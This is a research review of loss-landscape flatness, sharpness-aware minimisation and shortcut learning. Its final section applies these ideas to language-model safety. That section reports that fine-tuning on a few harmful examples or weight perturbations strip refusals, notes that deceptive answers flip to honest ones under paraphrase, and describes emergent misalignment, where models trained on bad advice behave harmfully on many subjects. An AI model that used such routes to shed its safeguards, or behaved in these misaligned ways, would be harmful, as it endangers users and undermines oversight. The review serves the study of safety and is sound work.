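Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tracked relative flatness during grokking. Higher values of this measure mean a sharper minimum. The value stayed high while the network memorised the training data, then fell steeply around the time the network began to generalise.

One experiment tested whether flatness causes better generalization by training image classifiers with an extra term that rewarded sharpness. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed at about 60% with this term, compared with about 78% at best. When the term was removed after 200 epochs, accuracy recovered, and the relative flatness measure, which is lower for flatter solutions, fell from 2,210 to 1.9 by the end of training.

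Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation, but they do not claim that it is sufficient. A flat network can still fail if the features it learned from the training data do not represent new data well. The extra term also conflicts with the ordinary loss, because it works well only while the network is uncertain about its answers. Standard regularisation also helped the recovery after the term was removed, so the change in flatness may not explain all of the recovery.

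Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested directly whether flatness is enough, using SAM, the method that also trains for low loss at nearby points. None of 180 runs with SAM alone learned modular addition. Of 200 runs with weight decay, some of which also used SAM, 99% did. These are averages for a one-layer transformer and the prime 113, where ρ is how far away SAM looks for high loss:

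| Training | Runs that generalised | Validation accuracy | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0 of 5 | 30.7% | 0.0021 | 48 |
| SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 42.1% | 0.000013 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 1 | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 1.27 | 2,072 |

Both groups of networks that failed were flatter than both groups that succeeded, as measured by the largest eigenvalue. Networks trained with weight decay alone were flatter than those trained with neither weight decay nor SAM, as measured by relative flatness, which fits Han and colleagues' result. But networks trained with SAM alone were much flatter still by that second measure, and they failed.

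The eigenvalues are averages over three runs and vary a lot. Weight decay also tends to limit a network's confidence, which alone can make a cross-entropy minimum look sharper. The failed networks still got 30% or more of the validation pairs right, compared with about 1% for guessing, so they may not have relied purely on memorisation. The results still show that a very flat solution can fail to generalise.

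Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network eventually adopts the rule because it needs smaller weights than the memorised answers. Harwani uses a small ReLU network to show how this can happen even when both solutions have the same Hessian trace. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. One solution memorises the training examples, using a separate neuron for each. The other uses four neurons, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and is right on every possible input.

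In both solutions, exactly one neuron responds to each training example, and each output is equally sensitive to that neuron's weights, so the Hessian traces are equal. With d = 10, 100 training examples and Harwani's scale parameter set to 1, both traces are 12. But the squared weights add up to 9,200 in the memorising network and 16 in the network that implements the rule, so weight decay strongly favours the rule.

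The largest eigenvalues differ, however. In the memorising network, the curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, with 0.12 in each. In the rule network, each neuron contributes to the outputs for about 25 examples, so a change to its weights can move all of those outputs together. This concentrates the curvature and makes the largest eigenvalue about 1. A general rule can therefore be sharper than memorisation in its most curved direction, because many examples depend on the same weights.

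### Volume is not curvature

The argument from simplicity is about how much space a solution takes up, which the Hessian does not measure directly. On the interval from −1 to 1, the loss x² is below 0.0001 when x is within 0.01 of zero, which is 1% of the interval. The loss x⁴ is below 0.0001 when x is within 0.1 of zero, which is 10%. Lowering the threshold to 10⁻⁸ reduces these shares to 0.01% and 1%, so the advantage of x⁴ grows from tenfold to a hundredfold.

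Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function, describes this growth with an exponent. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is at most c above its lowest value. For small c,

V(c) ≈ A · c^q,

where A is a constant and q is the local learning coefficient. It is ½ for x² and ¼ for x⁴. A lower coefficient means that the volume shrinks more slowly as c falls, and the theory treats the solution as simpler. If the loss curves upwards in k directions and is exactly flat in the rest, the coefficient is k/2.

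The coefficient doesn't depend on how steep those directions are. It is still ½ for 100x², although the second derivative is 200 instead of 2 and the region with loss below 0.0001 covers only 0.1% of the interval. Two solutions can have the same coefficient but different volumes, because volume also depends on A.

The theory was built for Bayesian inference, which gives every region of parameter space a probability based on the data and a prior. After n training examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of

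nL + q ln n,

where L is the loss at the solution, leaving out smaller terms. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 20, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. The simple solution is ahead until n reaches about 31,000, and then the complex one takes over. If their losses are equal, as they nearly are in most comparisons of shortcuts, the one with the lower coefficient is ahead at every n.

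### Measurements of competing solutions

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used this theory to study a transformer that can solve its task in two ways. The transformer reads up to 16 pairs of inputs and noisy outputs, all generated by one hidden linear rule, and predicts each output from the pairs before it. During training, the hidden rule always comes from a fixed set of M rules.

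The transformer can memorise the M rules and identify which ones best match the pairs it is given. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear rule to data, which also works for rules outside the set. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training rules but fails on new ones, so it behaves like a shortcut.

With up to 128 rules, the fully trained transformers had memorised them. With 362 or more, they used something close to ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 rules, they first moved towards ridge regression during training and then moved away from it. With 64 rules, for instance, the loss on new rules was lowest at step 9,200 of 150,000 and rose afterwards.

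Carroll and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient by sampling parameters near each trained network, favouring those with low loss, and measuring how much the loss rose on average. For small M, the memorising networks had a lower coefficient than the ridge networks. Their coefficient grew with M and overtook the ridge value at about the point where transformers began to learn ridge regression before memorising. Ridge regression, the general method, was therefore more complex than memorising when there were few rules to memorise and simpler when there were many. This is the clearest example of the intended solution going from more complex to simpler than its rival while the intended rule stays the same.

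This is not a controlled comparison on one training set, because each M gives different training data and Carroll and colleagues measured the memorising and ridge solutions in networks trained with different M. The coefficient for memorising also stopped growing above 32 rules, which they did not expect. The theory implies that the transformers should always memorise eventually, but with many rules they never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues add that their trade-off between loss and complexity does not explain grokking, where a network moves to a simpler solution with equal loss.

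Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated volume itself, as the probability that random starting weights would land in the region around a trained network where its outputs stay nearly the same. To find the region's size, they adapted Huang and colleagues' method of measuring how far it extends in random directions. They chose directions in which the region was likely to extend far, because a few such directions account for most of the volume and random draws usually miss them. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability was one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

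Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained by Huang and colleagues' poisoning method. By the end of training, the poisoned network generalised worse and had the smaller volume, which agrees with the description-length argument for flat minima. But for much of training, until about 30,000 steps, the poisoned network had the larger volume. They explain that poisoning held the network back at first, so it had learned less. A large volume can therefore mean that a network has found a simple rule or that it has not learned much yet.

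For both networks, the volume shrank with the size of the allowed change roughly as it would if every direction were quadratic. The exponents were about the same, so the difference in volume came from the constant A, which the local learning coefficient leaves out. However, these exponents are not local learning coefficients in the usual sense, because the regions depend on changes in output, not training loss.

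Scherlis and Belrose also separate a region's volume from the effect of training. The probability that training ends in a region is the region's volume, measured under the distribution of starting weights, multiplied by how strongly training concentrates networks there. They doubt that volume and loss alone decide the outcome in real networks. Most runs will end in a small region if training concentrates networks there strongly enough.

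### A strong cue that is easy to learn but sharp

A network with four weights shows how these measures can disagree. Its output is

f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂,

where x₁ is the intended feature and x₂ is a shortcut cue. The only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4 and label 1, and the loss is (f − 1)². Both cues enter the formula in the same way, so neither is simpler in form, but the shortcut's signal is four times as strong.

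Suppose all four weights start at 0.01 and gradient descent takes very small steps. Each weight grows in proportion to its partner, and the growth rate is four times as high for a₂ and b₂. When a₁ and b₁ have grown by a factor of g, a₂ and b₂ have grown by a factor of g⁴. The loss reaches zero when g is about 2.7. By then, a₁ and b₁ are only 0.027 while a₂ and b₂ are almost 0.5, so the shortcut cue supplies 99.9% of the output.

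At any zero-loss setting, the Hessian trace is

2(a₁² + b₁²) + 32(a₂² + b₂²).

The balanced intended solution, with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other weights at zero, has a trace of 4. The balanced shortcut, with a₂ = b₂ = ½, has a trace of 16, so training goes almost all the way to the sharper solution. Balancing the weights gives the flattest version of each solution, so the rescaling symmetry does not explain the difference. But filter normalisation removes the difference, giving both solutions a normalised curvature of 4 if each weight counts as a filter.

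| | Intended | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the output after training | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Hessian trace | 4 | 16 |
| Filter-normalised curvature | 4 | 4 |
| Local learning coefficient | ½ | ½ |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | ½ |
| Relative volume, prior width 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Relative volume, prior width 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

The last two rows compare the low-loss volume in a small ball around each solution, under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The low-loss region is half as thick around the shortcut, because the output there changes twice as fast. But the shortcut has smaller weights, which are more probable under the prior. The prior's standard deviation therefore determines which solution has the larger volume. At 0.5, the smaller weights outweigh the thinner region and the shortcut has ten times the volume, while at 2 the intended solution has more.

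Ease of learning, curvature and volume can therefore lead to three different conclusions about the same two solutions. If the intended feature were the one with a value of 4, the table's columns would swap, and the intended solution would be easier to learn and sharper. A feature's strength can matter in larger networks too. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that networks in their model of shortcut learning first learn the features that explain more of the variation in the data.

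The four-weight network also shows that two common ways of steering training can favour different solutions. Of all the zero-loss settings, the balanced shortcut has the smallest sum of squared weights, so weight decay favours it. The balanced intended solution has the lowest Hessian trace, so a method that minimised the trace would favour that solution.

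## Does training for flatness reduce reliance on shortcuts?

On present evidence, training for flatness does not reliably reduce reliance on shortcuts. It can help a network learn cues that ordinary training neglects, but those cues sometimes include the shortcut.

Searching for flat minima should weaken shortcuts if intended solutions are flatter, and strengthen them if shortcuts are flatter. This looks like a cleaner test than comparing plots, but methods that find flat minima also change which features a network learns during training.

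### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Most of the experiments use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

min over θ of [ max over ‖β‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + β) ],

where ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the worst β exactly would be slow. For small ρ, though, L(θ + β) ≈ L(θ) + βᵀ∇L(θ), which is largest when β points along the gradient. Each update therefore has two steps:

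1. Climb a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, to θ̃ = θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.
2. Compute the gradient at θ̃ and apply it to the original parameters: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ̃).

The exact gradient of the worst-case loss has another term, because the climb changes with θ. SAM drops that term, as Schapiro and Zhao (2024) explain in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Each SAM update needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary update.

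A simple example shows why this leads to flatter places. Suppose a valley has loss ½h(u)v², where u is the position along the valley floor, v is the distance from the floor, and h(u) is the curvature at that position. Ordinary gradient descent moves along the floor in proportion to ½h′(u)v², which is almost zero once v is small. SAM first climbs to a distance of about v + ρ, so its step along the floor is proportional to about ½h′(u)(v + ρ)². With v = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, that step is about 10,000 times as large, and it goes towards the flatter part of the valley.

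In the earlier four-weight network, the Hessian trace of a balanced zero-loss solution is 4 + 12s, where s is the share of the output that comes from the shortcut. Ordinary training ends near s = 1, and SAM with a small ρ would then slowly move the network towards the intended solution. If the strengths of the two cues were swapped, SAM would move the network towards the shortcut instead.

### Better encoding of neglected features

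Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, compared SAM with SGD on four datasets in which two features both predict the label:

- CelebA has photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, which correlates with gender.
- Waterbirds has pictures of land birds and water birds, usually on a matching background.
- CIFAR-MNIST joins aeroplanes to handwritten 0s and cars to 1s.
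- FMNIST-MNIST joins five kinds of clothing to five digits.

After training each network, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read each feature from the network's last internal layer. The probe's data contained every combination of the two features equally often, so it could not succeed by reading the wrong one. They called the feature with the lower probe error under SGD "easy" and the other "hard". These are the average probe errors over four runs:

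| Dataset | Easy feature | SGD | SAM | Hard feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | 10.9% | 8.7% | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Bird type | 11.7% | 7.8% | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit | 0.1% | 0.1% | Vehicle | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Digit | 5.8% | 0.3% | Clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM lowered the error for the hard feature on all four datasets, although on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST the improvement was no larger than the variation between runs. On CelebA and Waterbirds, however, the hard feature is what designers would usually call the shortcut. SAM's largest improvement in the hard feature was for gender, in a network meant to recognise hair colour.

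A probe measures what a network encodes, which may differ from what its classifier uses, as Springer and colleagues point out. A network could encode vehicles better and still label every image by its digit.

### Why SAM balances features

To find the mechanism, Springer and colleagues built a toy task with a simple linear feature and a harder spiral one, either of which was enough to get every label right. Their network kept the two apart until its last layer, where it computed

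v_easy·Φ_easy + v_hard·Φ_hard.

SGD learned the spiral poorly, while a simplified SAM that perturbs only the two last-layer weights learned both features well.

The climbing step weakens whichever feature contributes most. Suppose both weights are 1, and for some example with label 1, Φ_easy is 3 and Φ_hard is 1. With ρ = 0.5, the climb lowers v_easy to 0.53 and v_hard to only 0.84. This has two effects on the gradient that SAM then computes:

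- Examples that the easy feature already handles count for more. In logistic loss, this example's weight in the gradient rises from 0.018 to 0.082, so the network keeps learning from it.
- The hard feature learns faster relative to the easy one, because each feature's learning speed is proportional to its last-layer weight.

Springer and colleagues then added each effect to ordinary SGD. Each effect alone improved the spiral feature, and the two together matched SAM's performance. So in the toy task, a network can get SAM's benefit without searching for flat minima. In CelebA and Waterbirds, they confirmed the first effect but could not test the second directly, because ordinary networks do not keep features separate. They set aside the debate about flatness, so their results on photographs do not rule out some contribution from flatness.

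### Does SAM favour weak features or simple ones?

*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) found a similar suppression of strong features in networks like the four-weight one, but with any number of inputs and logistic loss. With one layer of weights, SAM ends with the same relative weights as gradient descent, but a two-layer network trained with SAM can rely on weak features first.

Their exact analysis covers one training example, equal starting weights and very small steps. If feature j has a value of μ_j, the product of its two weights grows at the rate

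2μ_j(1 − ρμ_j/n),

where n is the size of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. For features with values of 1 and 4 and ρ = 0.1, the rates are:

| Training | Weak feature | Strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 | 8 |
| SAM, n = 0.2 | 1 | −8 |
| SAM, n = 0.45 | 1.56 | 0.89 |
| SAM, n = 1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

When n is small, the strong feature shrinks while the weak one grows. As the weights grow, n rises and the strong feature becomes dominant. If the weights start too small, they all eventually shrink towards zero and the network learns nothing. The strong feature grows fastest throughout if the weights start large enough.

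The weak feature's lead is temporary here. Moon and colleagues prove that if the loss goes to zero and the relative weights converge, they converge to the same values as under gradient descent. Logistic loss keeps the weights growing, so SAM's uphill step of fixed length ρ has less and less effect. With squared error, the weights stay finite and SAM can keep favouring the weak feature. In a variant of SAM that limits each weight's change separately, the starting weights can also give a weak feature a permanent lead.

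Moon and colleagues also trained image classifiers on MNIST. Heat maps showed that the classifiers trained with SAM emphasized background pixels more than those trained with gradient descent. Background pixels are not the intended feature, so a shift towards weak features is not always an improvement.

Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that SAM amplifies the bias towards simple solutions. They study which minima are stable, meaning that training that starts nearby stays nearby. They assume that the loss is quadratic near a minimum and treat the size of the gradient in SAM's climbing step as constant.

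Chang and Khanna focus on coherence, which is high when different training examples produce curvature in the same directions. This happens when many examples share neurons. More coherent solutions can tolerate larger training steps, and Chang and Khanna argue that SAM strengthens this advantage.

They apply the theory to Harwani's example task, where the label is the product of the first two inputs. They build two-layer ReLU networks with one neuron for each combination of values of the first C inputs, so C = 2 takes four neurons and C = 5 takes 32. All these networks have the same Hessian trace if their weights have the same scale, but those with a smaller C are more coherent.

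This comparison has little to do with shortcuts, because the networks all compute the same rule in different ways and give the right answer on every possible input. They are also equally flat only when flatness is measured by the trace. The largest eigenvalue, like the coherence, falls roughly in proportion to 1/2^C. High coherence makes a solution more stable but a large eigenvalue makes it less stable, so the simpler networks' advantage is less clear than the paper suggests.

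In trained networks, SAM with ρ = 0.1 lowered the trace from 52.0 to 29.1. The number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in the network's features fell slightly, from 6.2 to 5.6. Coherence also fell, from 134 to 66, which is surprising if SAM favours coherent solutions.

The three results do not directly conflict. Springer and colleagues measured how well a network encodes a second useful feature, and Moon and colleagues studied which useful feature grows first. Chang and Khanna's analysis defines a solution as complex if it uses inputs that are irrelevant to the label. SAM could help a network learn a neglected feature and still discourage it from using irrelevant inputs.

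The findings conflict only if the simplicity result also applies to redundant cues. The CIFAR-MNIST results are evidence against this. Either cue was sufficient there, and SAM's test error rounded to zero, yet the SAM networks still encoded the harder cue better. Chang and Khanna cite Springer and colleagues as support, but that study found that SAM worked against simplicity bias.

### When the flattest solution memorises

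Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, used the same product-of-two-inputs task to test whether flatness explains SAM's success. They measured sharpness by the Hessian trace and ran SAM on one example at a time, a version that theory links to minimising the trace. The results depended on small changes to a two-layer ReLU network:

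| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant added to a neuron's input. It lets a neuron respond to only one training example. Without one, each neuron responds to about half of all possible inputs, so it cannot memorise examples this way. Layer normalisation rescales the neurons' outputs for each example to a standard size.

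For a network that fits its n training examples exactly under squared error, the trace is

(2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output for example i with respect to the weights. In the network with bias terms, each squared gradient is at least 2√(d + 1) for inputs of length d. With 30 inputs, the lowest possible trace is therefore about 22.3.

The four-neuron rule and the memorising network can both reach this minimum, as in Harwani's example. With 100 training examples, the memorising network outputs 0 on all the other inputs, more than a billion of them.

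In the experiments with bias terms, SAM reached a lower trace than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse. Its performance on new data declined after 4,000 passes through the training data. With layer normalisation, SAM generalised almost perfectly. The trace of the final solution cannot explain that success, because an equally flat memorising solution exists, so something else about SAM or the network must have helped.

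These experiments concern memorisation rather than shortcuts, but they show that even the lowest possible trace does not guarantee that a network has learned the rule.

### Weight averaging and unfamiliar images

Hopes that flatness would help out of distribution grew with Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*. Their method averages a network's weights over many consecutive training steps, stopping before it overfits. They tested it on five collections of images from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, training on all the domains but one and testing on the last. The average accuracies were:

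| Training | Without averaging | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| SAM | 64.5% | 65.5% |

Cha and colleagues measured flatness by the average rise in loss at a fixed distance from the solution. On PACS, the collection they examined most closely, SWAD found flatter solutions than ordinary training or SAM. They also proved that the loss in a new domain is at most the sum of the worst training loss near the solution, a measure of how much the domains differ, and a term for limited data. Flatness lowers the worst nearby training loss but not the difference between domains. The bound assumes that the same rule determines the labels in every domain.

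In the table, adding SAM to SWAD lowered accuracy. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their test on one domain, SAM's solutions had a Hessian trace about as low as those from weight averaging, but they were less accurate. Combining the two methods lowered the trace further but did not improve accuracy.

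Their own explanation is that averaging weights works much like averaging the predictions of several networks. For M networks with similar weights, the expected squared error is approximately

bias² + variance/M + (M − 1)/M · covariance.

Weight averaging reduces the errors that differ between networks but not the bias they share, so if every network relies on colour, their average does too. The method helps with unfamiliar-looking images, but Ramé and colleagues confirmed that it fails on ColoredMNIST, a standard test of shortcuts in which the link between colour and label reverses at test time.

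Later results for SAM itself are mixed. Schapiro and Zhao found that it raised out-of-distribution accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over Adam on four datasets. But they used a learning rate ten times as high for SAM as for Adam, which may explain some of the gain. Most of the gain came from digits with uniformly brighter pixels, a change that does not break any link between a cue and the label. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharper networks did better out of distribution in some comparisons. *Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026) does not address the question, despite its title, because it removes inputs with large weights in a simple classifier and never measures the loss landscape.

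### What a change under SAM can show

If SAM makes a network rely less on a shortcut, flatness is only one possible reason. SAM also changes how fast the network learns each feature, and Springer and colleagues reproduced that effect without seeking flatness. SAM may also change the network's confidence, which would change the measured curvature.

A failure is easier to interpret. If SAM finds a clearly flatter solution that still relies on the shortcut, flatness by that measure is not enough to prevent that reliance.

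Neither result would show that flat solutions are generally the intended ones, because SAM uses only the training loss. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, by contrast, uses images with and without the unwanted cue.

Researchers could run a stronger test by training networks from the same starting weights with SGD, with SAM, and with SGD plus the two balancing effects. They would then compare the networks' sharpness and reliance on the shortcut, using the same controls as in a direct comparison of the two solutions. If the balanced SGD network stopped relying on the shortcut without becoming flatter, flatness would be unnecessary for the improvement. If reliance on the shortcut fell only when sharpness did, across several pairs of cues, the case for flatness would be much stronger.

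## What do these comparisons show in large language models?

Researchers have mostly plotted behaviour around a single large language model. They have come closest to comparing two solutions in models trained on harmful advice. In that case, the solution that training tends to produce is one no developer would want, yet it is also more robust to changes in its weights than the alternative.

### Random and worst-case directions

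Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, plotted slices of the landscape around three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. At each point they measured the model's success rate on tests of general knowledge, maths, coding and safety (refusing harmful requests). They did not normalise their random directions, so a step of α adds noise of standard deviation α to every weight.

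The plots had flat floors and steep sides. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 1 up to α = 0.001, and the maths score stayed at 0.84 up to 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at 0.004, and to 0 by 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the flat part a basin. The other two uses of the word concern straight lines between solutions and where training ends up.

They then searched for the most damaging direction of the same length. Every score collapsed along that direction at the smallest step they plotted. The two results are compatible because a random direction in so many dimensions barely overlaps with the few steep ones.

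Fine-tuning can follow a steep direction too. Noise of 0.003 on every weight moves Qwen2.5-7B a total distance of about 251. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions moved it only 3.14, and fine-tuning on harmful examples moved it 0.071. But when Chen and colleagues plotted scores along the harmful direction, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities held up. A model can therefore lose its safety long before it moves as far as the edge of the basin.

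They also prove that tolerance of random noise limits the damage from any fine-tuning. If a model with noise σ on its weights scores p, then after moving a distance D it scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the noise is still present. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, this guarantee falls below 0.5 once D passes 0.0038. The harmful run moved about 18 times as far, so the bound says almost nothing about it.

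Noise tolerance was more useful for predicting forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with random noise on its weights and compared it with an ordinary one. The noise-trained model started with a slightly higher loss on general web text (2.97 against 2.94) but had the lower loss after both were fine-tuned on instructions (3.37 against 3.49).

The flat floor depends partly on how the score is computed. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, and noise lowers this to 0.73. The cross-entropy loss rises about 16-fold, from 0.02 to 0.31, but the model still picks the right answer, so its score doesn't change. When Chen and colleagues plotted likelihood instead of success, the landscape was smooth. They think this threshold effect is only part of the explanation, because inside the basin the model often words its answer differently and still gets it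 right.

Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B barely had one, and the 32-billion-parameter version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) warns that wide networks can look flat only because noise of a fixed total length is spread over more weights. Chen and colleagues added the same noise per weight at every size, so this effect can't explain their result.

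### Plotting safety instead of loss

Peng, Chen and colleagues had already found such a region for safety in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They studied chat versions of LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Their vertical axis was the attack success rate, the percentage of 80 harmful requests that the model did not refuse. They scaled each random direction to match the size of the weights in every layer, so α = 0.5 means a change half as large as the weights.

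All four models kept refusing harmful requests within some distance of their original weights and abruptly stopped refusing beyond it. Peng and colleagues named the region within that distance the safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines it as the part of a random slice, within chosen limits on the step size, where the attack success rate stays below a threshold.

Replacing the loss with a behaviour changes what the plot can show:

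- It can distinguish solutions that have the same training loss, as testing for a cow on a beach did in the earlier model.
- The usual arguments about curvature no longer apply. A score that counts refusals is flat almost everywhere and jumps when an answer changes, so its Hessian is zero or undefined.
- The model need not be at a minimum. With no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), some slightly perturbed versions of Vicuna were safer than Vicuna itself.
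- The result depends on the prompt and the scoring rule as well as the weights.

The system prompt can matter a lot. Peng and colleagues summarise a safety landscape with a score called VISAGE, which averages 100 minus the attack success rate over random steps. Removing the system prompt from Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 cut its score from 74.1 to 20.8, although the weights at the centre of the plot were the same.

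Detecting refusals by keyword, as was done here, can also mislead. The original LLaMA2 model, before safety training, sometimes repeated a system prompt containing those keywords, which counted as a refusal. At α = 0.5, LLaMA2-7B-chat produced gibberish, which counts as a successful attack if it contains no refusal keywords. However, the model was still fluent at most steps up to about 0.4, and at −0.25 it fluently answered a request for help with computer viruses. A basin also appeared with a separate safety classifier. Loss of fluency therefore doesn't explain the whole drop.

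Peng and colleagues thought the basin was unique to safety, because scores on knowledge tests changed gradually. Chen and colleagues found basins for other abilities too, and think the results differ because Peng and colleagues used likelihood to score those tests.

It is less clear whether the VISAGE score predicts the risk from fine-tuning. LLaMA2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2's attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%, and Vicuna's rose from 2.5% to 89.2%. The model with the higher score had the lower rate, as predicted, but this compares only two models, and both lost most of their safety. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones during fine-tuning kept LLaMA2's rate at 0.2%.

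*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why harmless fine-tuning can also damage safety. In this theory, safe behaviour depends on a few steep directions, which random steps mostly miss, as in the earlier network A. Fine-tuning may start out perpendicular to these directions and then curve towards them. Under the theory's assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16. Because the theory assumes that the fine-tuning path curves this way, it does not show that every harmless dataset will cause a collapse.

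Unsafe behaviour can be more fragile than safe behaviour. Peng and colleagues found that small random changes to the weights often stopped jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that deceptive answers often flipped to honest ones when the researchers paraphrased the question, resampled the answer or added noise to the model's internal activations, while honest answers were more stable. Paraphrasing, resampling and activation noise leave the weights unchanged, so these tests do not measure flatness in the loss landscape.

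### Narrow and broad misalignment

A model fine-tuned on harmful examples in one area may start behaving badly in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training models on code with hidden security flaws. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then produced it more cleanly by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

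A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give harmful answers on many subjects. Both solutions fit the training data, so questions outside medicine serve as the diagnostic set.

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the broad solution. To obtain the narrow one, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere:

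loss on the bad advice + λ · KL divergence from the original model on other subjects,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is zero if the model answers those other questions exactly as it did before.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compares the two solutions on efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how low the loss on the bad advice gets for a given size of change to the weights. Stability is how little that loss rises when the weights are perturbed. The broad solution did better on both, and on this basis the paper describes it as "much easier to achieve".

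This supports a link between flatness (tolerance to perturbations) and the solution that training prefers. But efficiency alone could produce the difference in flatness. For the same size of change to the weights, the more efficient solution is more confident, and that can be enough to make it look flatter, as in the earlier one-weight model. If training stops both solutions at the same loss, the more efficient one can be sharper, because its outputs respond more strongly to each perturbation of the weights. Researchers comparing flatness therefore have to specify whether they hold the loss or the size of the weight change fixed.

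The result does not link flatness to the desired solution, because a developer would want neither solution. Both give bad medical advice, which the training loss rewards. If anything, the broad solution is worse, because it does harm in more areas. In modular addition, by contrast, the general solution was the intended one. A preference for general solutions can therefore help or hurt, depending on what the training data reward.

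In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules to check whether a different schedule would lead to a less broadly misaligned solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also behaved better. The largest difference in behaviour within such a pair was about 16 or 17 points out of 100 on 24 test questions, but only about 2 on 320 questions about harmful behaviour, so the larger gaps were probably noise.

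Changing the schedule was evidently not enough to reach a narrow solution in this case. The runs may all have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that were equally misaligned. Zhang and colleagues did not measure sharpness and leave that for future work.

Chen and colleagues suggest another geometric explanation. They computed one gradient direction from insecure code and another from secure code, then moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights along each. The model kept its general knowledge about equally well in both directions, but its refusals failed much sooner in the insecure one. This shows that the insecure direction is worse for safety, but it doesn't explain why training generalises broadly. The plots start from the original model and don't compare a narrow solution with a broad one. They also measure refusals of harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment appears in answers to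 ordinary questions.

### How broad is the broad solution?

The contrast between narrow and broad is partly a matter of degree. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and dataset on 822 prompts. They measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representations, then scored how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer was. Prompts farther from the training data tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

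The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

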